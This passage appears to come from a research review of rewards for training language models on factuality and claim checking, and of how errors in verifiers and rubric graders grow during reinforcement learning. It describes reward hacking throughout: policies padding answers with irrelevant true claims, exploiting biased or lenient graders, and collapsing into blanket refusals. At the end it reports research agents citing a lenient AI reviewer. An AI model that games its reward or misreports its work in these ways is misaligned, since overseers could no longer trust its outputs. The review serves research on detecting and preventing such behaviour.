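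*IdeaAnchor* (2026) instead bases its criteria on whether a proposal responds to gaps in earlier research, and a proposal can get full marks with a completely different method from the reference. This requires general criteria about methods, which may be easier to satisfy with vague language. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a model to write mathematical proofs, keeps specific criteria but tells the grader to give credit for any valid step that plays the same logical role. Judging such alternatives is easier in a proof, where the grader can check whether the step works, than in a plan for an experiment that nobody has run.

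Sometimes a model's output is meant to resemble published work. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) rewards a model for proposing topics that match later papers, and uses earlier papers as negative examples so that the rubric doesn't reward repeating old work. For a model meant to improve on the literature, a direct test would be to collect plans that use different methods from the paper's but that experts rate at least as highly, and count how many criteria the grader wrongly marks as failed.

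## Verdicts on claims as rewards

Rubrics reward the features of a good answer, while claim checking can reward the simpler property of whether the answer's statements are true. Developers either train a model to check claims and reward it when its verdict matches an expert's, or train a model to write and reward it when a checker accepts its claims.

### Training the checker

A checker can reach the right verdict by luck, since there are only a few to choose from. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) therefore bases the reward on the evidence as well as the verdict. The language model being trained, which has 3 billion parameters, searches a fixed collection of texts up to three times, then returns a verdict and the passages that justify it.

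reward = label × validity + evidence + format

The label is worth 2 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Following the format is worth 1. The evidence score is the number of passages that both the policy and the annotators chose, divided by the number that either chose. The validity weight is 1 if the policy found all the annotators' passages, 0.5 if it found more than half, and 0 otherwise. For claims whose correct verdict is "not enough information", the weight is always 1, because there may be no passage to find.

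Suppose a claim is true and two passages are needed to show it:

| What the policy returns | Label × validity | Evidence | Format | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Supported", both passages | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| "Supported", both passages and an irrelevant one | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 3.67 |
| "Refuted", both passages | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Supported", one passage | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| "Supported", no passages | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

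A correct verdict without evidence receives a smaller reward than a wrong verdict with all the necessary evidence. This is because the policy may have guessed or checked only one part of the claim, and a full reward would reinforce that shortcut. When the researchers removed the validity weight, the share of a Qwen model's responses that cited all the necessary evidence fell sharply after about 60 training steps.

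The training claims came from Wikipedia, but the researchers also tested the models on SciFact. There, the Qwen model got both the verdict and the evidence right for 38.8% of claims, up from 22.8% before training. This is slightly better than the much larger GPT-4o (38.3%), but only because of one verdict:

| Correct verdict | Before training | After training | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 2.1% | 11.4% | 16.5% |
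| Refuted | 2.5% | 14.8% | 19.0% |
| Not enough information | 63.7% | 90.3% | 79.3% |

More than half of the gain comes from the verdict "not enough information", for which the test did not require complete evidence. The reward encourages this verdict, because a policy that has found no evidence gets no credit for the label if it answers "supported", even correctly, but can still get a reward of 2 by answering "not enough information". If such a cautious checker were used to reward another model, many true claims would get no reward.

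In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to check claims on the open web, with up to 30 searches and page visits per claim. The software hides fact-checking sites and pages published after the claim, so the model can't simply look up the verdict. The model first imitated 4,361 examples of successful checking, then trained by reinforcement learning on claims it had misjudged at least once in three tries.

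reward = verdict + economy + format

A correct verdict is worth 1, good format 0.05, and economical searching at most 0.15. The economy bonus depends on t, the number of searches and visits in an attempt, and on t_min, the fewest in any correct attempt at the same claim that used more than three:

economy = 0.15 × 2^(−⌊(t − t_min) / 2⌋), up to a maximum of 0.15

The brackets mean rounding down. If t_min is 5, an attempt with 5 or 6 calls gets the full bonus, one with 7 or 8 gets 0.075, and one with 9 or 10 gets about 0.04. Attempts with three calls or fewer get no bonus, so the policy gains nothing by giving up early. If no correct attempt used more than three calls, no attempt gets a bonus.

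The bonus for making fewer calls is so small that a wrong verdict can never earn more than 0.20, while a correct one earns at least 1. But when all the attempts at a claim are correct, GRPO magnifies the small differences in their bonuses, so a lucky verdict after five calls earns more than a thorough check that took nine. Veri-R1's evidence score would reduce this problem, but it requires a list of the right passages, and nobody can list every web page that might settle a claim.

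| Accuracy of the OpenFC model | Before training, with search | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 68.6% | 69.2% | 89.9% |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 30.0% | 40.4% | 57.3% |
| Climate-FEVER (climate claims) | 42.3% | 43.7% | 47.2% |
| Average of six tests | 50.6% | 57.7% | 70.4% |

The final average is higher than GPT-5.4's with web search (65.0%). Reinforcement learning also reduced the number of calls per claim from 9.9 to 9.1. The large gain on SciFact needs some caution because SciFact supplied part of the training data. The SciFact training claims were all either supported or refuted, so the model had to learn about missing and conflicting evidence from general fact-checking collections. Its accuracy is much lower on HealthFC and Climate-FEVER, which were new to the model.

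### Training on scientific verdicts alone

A few studies train models only on scientific or medical claims. In *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search*, Wang, Ma and Ni (2026) trained a small model called BioCheck Agent on SciFact's verdicts. It searches PubMed and writes a report that lists the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict.

reward = verdict + 0.5 × search + evidence − invention

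A correct verdict scores 1. The search term is the share of queries that combine keywords with "AND" or "OR". The invention term is the share of the listed evidence with a made-up source or a quotation that doesn't match the abstract. For the evidence term, another language model estimates how strongly each abstract supports or refutes the claim. The score for each side of the report is the average of these estimates times (1 − e^(−N)), where N is the number of abstracts. Three fully convincing abstracts score 0.95.

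The reward adds the evidence scores for both sides. This encourages the policy to look for contrary evidence, but the combined score can outweigh the verdict. A report with the wrong verdict and three convincing abstracts on each side could earn 0.5 + 1.9 = 2.4. A report with the right verdict and three abstracts on only one side could earn almost the same, 1 + 0.5 + 0.95 = 2.45. On a settled question, the policy could gain by presenting weak abstracts as opposing evidence, if the model that scores the evidence accepts them.

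Training raised BioCheck Agent's accuracy by 9.95% on SciFact and by 7.03% on HealthFC, which it had not trained on. Rewarding only the verdict worked about as well on SciFact but helped little on HealthFC. Similarly, in the OpenFC study, plain GRPO raised accuracy on SciFact from 69.2% to 81.4% but lowered it from 62.5% to 52.5% on an unfamiliar set of recent claims. Rewarding only the verdict seems to teach habits that suit the training dataset. BioCheck Agent must answer "supported" or "refuted", so it can't report that the evidence is insufficient.

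*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) uses true-or-false statements from Brazil's official clinical guidelines. An answer receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and includes at least 50 words of reasoning. The minimum length discourages bare guesses, but half of all guesses will be right, and a right guess with 50 words of filler receives the same reward as a reasoned answer.

*MedRAGChecker* (2026) applied GRPO to four biomedical claim checkers already trained on labeled examples and found no consistent improvement.

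### Rewarding a writer for claims that pass

The use of claim checking to train models that write began with a simpler method in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). A model wrote several answers to the same prompt, and software used either reference texts or the model's own confidence to estimate how truthful each answer's claims were on average. Training then made the model favor the more truthful answer of each pair. Because the preferred answer could still contain false sentences, *Mask-DPO* (2025) has the model learn only from the correct sentences in that answer and the incorrect ones in the other.

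Both methods use answers collected before training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, check answers as the model learns:

1. The policy writes four answers to a question.
2. A second language model splits each answer into claims.
3. A program searches the web for each claim, and the second model decides whether the results support it.
4. A formula turns the number of supported claims into a reward, and a form of GRPO updates the policy.

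The original version of this checker, VeriScore, took about two minutes per answer. The researchers ran its steps in parallel, which cut the time to less than five seconds.

Precision, the share of claims that are supported, is the obvious reward for step 4, but a policy trained on it alone can raise its reward by making fewer claims. An answer with 2 claims, both supported, scores 100%, while one with 20 claims, 18 of them supported, scores 90%, although it contains nine times as many supported claims.

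The next table compares several ways of scoring an answer with T claims. The sources support S of those claims and are assumed to contradict the rest.

| Answer | S/T | S/(T + 1) | S/(T + 1) + 0.1 × ln(1 + S) | F1, if 20 facts are expected | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 of 2 supported | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 18 of 20 supported | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.15 | 0.90 | 0 |
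| 30 of 40 supported | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0 |

The "+ 1" was meant to prevent division by zero, but by itself it makes the 20-claim answer score higher than the 2-claim one. The logarithm adds a reward for detail that grows more slowly as the answer gets longer.

### What the extra terms make worse

A model can also raise these scores with true but irrelevant statements. Early in their work, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They therefore added a relevance term to the reward, worth 0.1 when a language model judges the answer better than one from the untrained model. The table shows averages over six tests. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the answer to the untrained model's.

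| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision, as S/(T + 1) | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and a little detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

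Rewarding detail without relevance gave the highest precision but the least useful answers. Adding a relevance term made the answers more useful and slightly lowered precision, but weighting detail heavily reversed the gain in usefulness. This follows from the formula, since adding ten true but irrelevant claims to the answer with 18 of 20 claims supported raises the reward in the last row by 0.09, almost as much as the relevance term adds.

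*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a policy rewarded only for truthfulness. On questions based on Wikipedia, precision rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall, a measure of how many expected facts the answer covers, fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. To improve recall, the paper adds a checklist of facts that the model produced in eight attempts before this training and that Wikipedia supports. With half of the factual reward based on the checklist, precision was 55.2% and recall 68.1%. The checklist also avoids searching during training, but it can't reward a fact that the model couldn't already produce.

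Another way to reduce false claims is to reward admitted uncertainty. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives an answer a reward of 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in it, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" also earns 1. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model this way mostly removed false claims. The number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

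That good result depends on a separate penalty for moving too far from the original model, which keeps the policy informative. Under the reward alone, declining is always at least as good as answering, because a policy that is right with probability q gets an average reward of q for answering and 1 for declining. Long answers also do badly, because a single contradicted claim fails the whole answer. When the researchers weakened the penalty, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers.

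A model still has a reason to answer if declining earns less than a correct answer. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. One of them, KnowRL, gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the probability of a correct answer is q, answering earns 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 on average, so it beats declining only when q is above two thirds. On difficult questions, this scheme still favors refusing everything, and some of the reproduction runs did collapse into refusals.

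A model that doubts one claim can still give the rest of its answer. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model state its confidence in each claim and leaves out the least certain ones. The Brier score could be used to reward honest confidence. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, have the model mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then base its answer on the reliable steps. They trained the model on examples of this, without a reward. On five tests, this training raised a Qwen model's average F1, which counts both precision and detail, from 65.6 to 69.1, and further training raised it to 70.6. A method that declines whole questions scored 30.2.

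### Do the gains hold up?

Luo and colleagues also retested two of the rewards on the same Qwen model. F1 was 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and 65.8 with the all-or-nothing reward, so neither changed it much. On a Llama model, both rewards raised F1 from 61.5 to about 68, which suggests that the benefit depends on the starting model.

Amatya and colleagues found even smaller gains when they trained a Llama model with each of the five methods and gave all the versions the same tests. None was substantially better than the untrained model. One method had the highest precision on biographies, but only because its answers had shrunk to a single short sentence. However, the researchers used smaller training budgets than the original studies. When they tried to reproduce *Learning to Reason for Factuality* in its original setup, they ran only a tenth of the published training. Their results are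 good evidence that the gains are fragile, but they don't show that the methods fail with full training.

They also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with the *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reward, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. This is a loophole, but the other methods that produced long answers had similar or higher rates, so training may not have taught the model to exploit it.

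VeriScore is more reliable when it accepts a claim than when it rejects one. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected. A model trained on these verdicts would seldom be rewarded for a false claim but would often lose reward for a true one.

### From encyclopedic facts to scientific claims

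These writing studies mostly use biographies and general questions, and none tests whether the reward makes a model describe research findings more accurately. The closest evidence is for the all-or-nothing reward, which Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. The trained model declined 27.5% of them and got 60.9% of the rest right, compared with 49.4% of attempted questions before training. When it had to answer every question, it got 48.8% right, compared with 48.2% before training, so it had learned when to decline but hardly any more science.

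The evidence is better for checkers. Veri-R1 improved on SciFact after training on Wikipedia claims, so some skill at searching and comparing carries over to scientific claims. But OpenFC's score of 47.2% on Climate-FEVER shows that a checker can still lack much of the skill it needs.

Rewarding a model for claims that a search can support may also teach it to leave out detail when it writes about science. An encyclopedic fact, such as a person's birthplace, usually has one answer that appears on many pages, but a scientific finding may appear in only one paper and hold only under certain conditions. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points in people over 60 with kidney disease. A search will easily find support for the claim "the drug lowers blood pressure", but it must find that trial to support the full claim. The model can then get a higher reward by omitting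 the dose, the patients and the size of the effect. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw a similar drift toward general statements in a model trained with VeriScore, even on everyday questions.

Verdicts also depend on the choice of sources. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. Specialized findings are probably even harder to trace, so more true claims would go unrewarded. A reward that penalizes only contradictions avoids this problem, but it would also leave a false claim unpenalized if no retrieved paper addressed it.

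When papers conflict, as those on alcohol and cancer in SciFact-Open do, a checker that looks for support could pass a claim on either side. One that looks for contradictions could fail both, and the policy would then get more reward by not mentioning the subject. A reward based on separate claims also gives no particular credit for explaining why the studies disagree.

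## How verifier errors grow under training

Before using one of these checkers to reward a model, a developer would normally test the checker on answers whose correctness is known. Suppose it accepts 10% of the wrong answers and rejects 15% of the right ones. Those rates apply to the test answers. By the end of training, the model's answers have changed, and the checker's error rates on them can be much higher.

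### Random errors slow learning

Let p be the share of the policy's answers that are right, f the false acceptance rate and m the false rejection rate. Right answers earn a reward with probability 1 − m and wrong ones with probability f, so the expected reward is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − f − m)

If the errors are random, f and m stay the same during training. The policy can then raise its reward only by raising p, and this works as long as f + m is below 1. In the example, 1 − f − m is 0.75, so the reward rises with p three quarters as fast as it would with a perfect verifier. If f + m equals 1, right and wrong answers earn the same on average and the policy learns nothing. If f + m is above 1, wrong answers earn more on average than right ones.

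Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this to GRPO. The average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by (1 − f − m) divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. They trained a small model to write Python code and randomly corrupted its rewards. Its accuracy rose when f + m was below 1 and fell when it was above 1. In their theory, random errors below that limit affect only how fast the policy learns, and it eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier.

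The delay is longest on hard questions. For the example verifier, the formulas give:

| Answers that are right | Rewarded answers that are right | Advantage gap with a perfect verifier | Advantage gap with this verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 68% | 2.50 | 1.73 |
| 5% | 31% | 4.59 | 2.18 |

When only 5% of the answers are right, more than two thirds of the rewards go to wrong answers, and the gap between right and wrong answers is less than half of what it should be. If the policy can't solve a question at all, it can learn only from the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 16 wrong answers is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. The real chance is somewhat lower, because identical answers usually get identical verdicts. GRPO gives a single accepted answer in a group of 16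 an advantage of +3.87. If the errors are random, the verifier will accept a different wrong answer next time, and the resulting updates mostly cancel out.

Policies can tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi describe a Qwen model that scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed with rewards reversed on 30% of the questions, although the formula predicts only slower learning. False acceptances also did more harm than false rejections at the same value of f + m. The formula is therefore a fair guide to the direction of learning, but it doesn't guarantee the result of a real training run with a limited budget.

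### Errors the policy can repeat

A false acceptance rate of 10% can also mean that the verifier always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up 10% of wrong answers at the start of training, and rejects all others.

| | Random errors | Errors on one kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for a right answer | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average reward for that kind of wrong answer | 0.10 | 1.00 |
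| Average reward for other wrong answers | 0.10 | 0 |
| Most rewarding policy | Always right | Always wrong in that way |

The two verifiers have the same error rates before training. But with the second, a policy that gives only that kind of wrong answer earns an average reward of 1.00, while a policy that is always right earns 0.85. If training produces the first policy, the second verifier's false acceptance rate rises from 10% to 100% without any change to the verifier.

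This is reward hacking, which can happen without any intent on the policy's part. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and defines hacking as growth in the bias part. According to Gupta and Joshi, the researchers planted eight biases in graders. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

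In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied how verifier errors develop by training two small models on long sums with decimals. A program could grade every answer accurately, so the researchers could add errors of their choice and still track the true score. Random errors at moderate rates only delayed learning, and so did systematic false rejections, even when the verifier rejected every answer written in English. In that case, one of the models learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

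Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. One verifier accepted answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all answers earned the same reward and learning stalled. A second version accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It made fewer mistakes at the start but produced a worse model, probably because it pushed answers consistently too high or too low. A developer who compared only the initial false acceptance rates would have chosen the more harmful verifier.

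Other verifiers accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The result depended on what else the model tended to do when it used the word. With a harmless opening word, accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 85.6% after training with a perfect verifier. Accuracy fell to 0.6% with another word, which the model tended to use when it invented a program's output instead of calculating.

False acceptances don't always become more common during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tasks whose tests accepted some faulty code. The share of code wrongly accepted did not grow over training, and accuracy on separate tests barely fell. One likely reason is that each test had a different gap, so no single habit could exploit them all. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to code with real bugs, but these bugs were concentrated in tasks the researchers could identify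 in advance.

A policy's errors can also become harder to catch simply because it has improved. The drop in detection rate from 68% to 17% in Gupta and Joshi's survey comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), where a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model checked mathematics without an answer key. The higher rate is for errors by a weak model, which often contradicted itself, and the lower rate is for errors by a strong model, whose wrong solutions were coherent throughout. If the false rejection rate were 15% in both cases, 1 − f − m would fall from 0.53 to 0.02, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. The actual loss was smaller because the verifiers also recognized more of the strong models' right answers. The study compares different models rather than one model at different stages of training, so it is only indirect evidence of what happens during a run.

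### When reward rises and correctness falls

A rising reward can hide a falling success rate. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens for a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Let A be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, which is also the average reward, and h the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are right is then

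A(1 − h)

Suppose A rises from 60% to 80% while h rises from 30% to 60%. The reward has gone up by a third, but the share of right answers has fallen from 42% to 32%. In general, correctness falls whenever

A × (growth rate of h) > (1 − h) × (growth rate of A)

Two effects can make h grow. First, training reinforces accepted errors in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so common errors are reinforced more. Second, the change that moves a policy from rejected answers to right ones can favor accepted errors even more, if they share the features that training is reinforcing. This second effect can also reduce h.

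In one of the researchers' simulations, correctness kept rising when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when 50% were. These thresholds are specific to that simulation, but they suggest that starting with hard questions is most dangerous. In the earlier example, 69% of the rewarded answers were wrong when the policy got 5% of its answers right. If many of those wrong answers shared a repeatable habit, training could quickly spread it.

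Moya and colleagues also prove that the training log alone isn't enough to detect the problem. The log contains questions, answers and verdicts, and it would be the same whether every accepted answer was right or half were wrong. No program given only the log can therefore always tell the two cases apart without outside information about which answers are right.

### Rubric graders in medicine and science

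The most relevant evidence for science comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. In some runs the reward came from a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and in others from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training.

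Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met but all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Field | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 4.8% | 15 to 21%, with no upward trend |
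| Strong | Science | 5.5% | 19 to 28%, with no upward trend |

The last column is much higher than the one before it, but most of that difference may not be hacking. New credits come from criteria that the policy had been failing, so relatively few of them are deserved, in the same way that few rewarded answers to hard questions are right. The growth under the weak grader is more worrying. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

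Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak grader made about seven times as many. These mistakes are also known from fixed tests, and include passing a compound criterion when the answer meets only part of it. The true share of undeserved credits is probably higher than the table shows, because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. The panel members are also language models, so they may miss some of the same mistakes the graders do.

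### An experiment with an exact reference

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided the need for a panel by choosing a task in which a program can calculate the true score. A set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. A model with 4 billion parameters has to explain the decision by naming the features responsible for it. The program can identify exactly which features those are, so it can score every explanation while a flawed verifier supplies the reward.

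The model's true score was 0.73 before training. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used as the reward | Score it reported late in training | True score on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks that the named features are enough to settle the decision | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks that the responsible features are among those named | 1.00 | 0.69 |
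| Checks only the decision | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Makes random errors about 15% of the features | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Uses an outdated set of rules | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language model judge | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The second and third verifiers err toward acceptance because neither penalizes naming irrelevant features. The policy learned to name more of them, and its explanations got worse while its reward approached the maximum. On new cases, the second verifier gave a score of 0.940 when the true score was 0.667. The verifier that checked only the decision soon accepted everything, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

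Random errors lowered the true score about as much as hacking did, so they aren't always harmless. But the noisy verifier also gave low scores, which would have alerted a developer to the problem. In the other cases, the verifier's score was a poor guide to how good the model was. Both good and bad models received a perfect 1.00, and training with the outdated rules produced good models that received low scores. GRPO-style training depends on how the verifier ranks a group of answers, and the outdated rules still ranked most answers correctly.

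The researchers could largely predict these outcomes by auditing the verifiers before training. They wrote explanations of known quality, including padded ones, and measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two. This seems to contradict Egashira and colleagues, who found that initial error rates were a poor guide, but the audit measured rankings and deliberately included the kinds of bad answers that training might produce.

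In ten further runs with different software and models, the verifier that ignored padding always did worse than the exact one. The shortfall was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and in three runs it was too small to rule out chance. These results therefore support the direction of the effect well for this narrow task, but not its size.

### Stronger and stricter graders

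A better grader helps, as the medical and science runs show. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern in another study, where training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But a good grader can be hard to find. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) compared five candidates with reference judgments on 40 medical answers. The best had an average correlation of 0.714, which accounts for only about half of the variation in the reference judgments. Zhou and colleagues found that verifier accuracy on hard mathematics problems leveled off at around 65%, however capable the verifier was.

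Even a grader that applies a rubric perfectly can reward bad answers if the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers covered more but were longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. The rubrics would need more criteria that penalize false or irrelevant statements, since improving the grader doesn't correct that imbalance.

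Using the policy as its own grader is risky because the policy may miss its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models check their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so most of the wrong verdicts were false acceptances.

If some error is unavoidable, Arunkumar and colleagues recommend a verifier that errs toward rejection. But the strict verifier in *Abstain-R1* (2026) gave so few rewards that the model first had to learn from worked examples.

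### Panels of graders

Several graders are better than one only if they make different mistakes. If an answer has to pass three graders, each with a false acceptance rate of 10%, and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of wrong answers pass all three. If all three accept the same tenth of the wrong answers, 10% still pass. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyzes the cases in between and concludes that developers should measure false acceptance on errors made by the model being checked. Errors that another model made, or that a researcher planted, may not reveal which of that model's errors the graders tend to accept.

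Judges on real panels share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models carried about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses disagreement among graders as part of the reward, so that contested scores can count differently from agreed ones. This method can't help with the 51 items, because the judges all agreed on them.

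### Audits against a trusted check

Audits provide information that a training log lacks. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this every tenth step was enough that training which would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the perfect verifier every second step. In most cases the policy kept the habit that the flawed verifier rewarded, but learned to combine it with correct answers.

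Moya and colleagues instead used audits to correct each training step. A small model had to replace every digit in a sequence, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were right. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were right. The correction steers the model away from wrong answers found by audits, while leaving the growth in acceptance roughly unchanged. It raised correctness to 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

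The experiment's setup made hacking easier both to learn and to correct. The model had practiced the error before GRPO began, there was only one main error to learn, and a program could do the audits instantly. If a run produced 100,000 accepted scientific answers, auditing a quarter of them would require 25,000 expert reviews or experiments. Detecting a problem requires far fewer audits. If 30% of the accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 20 will contain at least one wrong answer more than 99.9% of the time. A developer could therefore use small audits to detect errors throughout training, even if it couldn't afford to correct every step.

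### Abstention and early stopping

Allowing the policy to say "I don't know" reduces false answers only if the penalty for them suits its ability. The earlier calculation for KnowRL's rewards extends to any penalty. If a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ, then answering beats declining when λ is below the threshold p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of being right. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested this on school mathematics problems with a model that was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, which gives a threshold of 2.34. When the penalty was a quarter of the threshold, the model still answered at least 97% of new problems after training. When it was four times the threshold, the model declined at least 99%, including every problem it had previously solved in all eight attempts. The model didn't learn to decline only the problems it was likely to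 get wrong at any penalty tested. Abstention also can't stop a policy from exploiting a flawed verifier, because a wrong answer that the verifier accepts incurs no penalty.

Another approach is to stop training before the damage outweighs the gains. The reward doesn't show when to stop, because in the runs with the weak rubric grader it was still rising when the panel's scores had leveled off or begun to fall. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't need a panel. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. While this likelihood is rising, the policy is still learning the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Stopping there saves the best version of the model but doesn't improve it. The signal also can't reveal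 a bad rubric, because it only measures how well the policy has learned the rubric.

Developers can also limit how training changes the model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a method that favors solutions whose reward changes little when the model's parameters change slightly. Without such a limit, a policy trained on mathematics problems with a small language model as the judge soon raised the judge's score, but its real accuracy peaked early. The method prevented the worst of this and improved final accuracy. But it assumes that the true reward varies smoothly, and its developers warn that it could cause reward hacking with some flawed rewards. When Moya and colleagues tried the method in one of their simulations, accepted errors still increased.

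Fixing a known weakness can leave others open. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that developers retrained on outputs that had fooled it. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search found outputs that fooled the retrained judge in 9 to 31% of cases. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defense against exploitable false acceptances during training, each on a single task or a few models.

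## Verifiers as judges of more capable AI

Auditing a verifier requires telling right answers from wrong ones. A program can do this for arithmetic and many coding problems. For new research, it usually takes an expert who has already worked on the same question, as two studies from 2026 show.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of access to Claude Opus 4.8, and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. One agent had tried a few ways of using a model's internal activity to detect a change in its input data. When those failed, it concluded that no such method would work.

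AI reviewers also read the drafts. One tool recommended accepting early versions, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, which is consistent with good judgment but also with rejecting every paper regardless of quality. It raised many of the same objections as the experts, but gave the most serious ones no more weight than minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't establish the AI reviewers' accuracy because neither agent produced a good paper.

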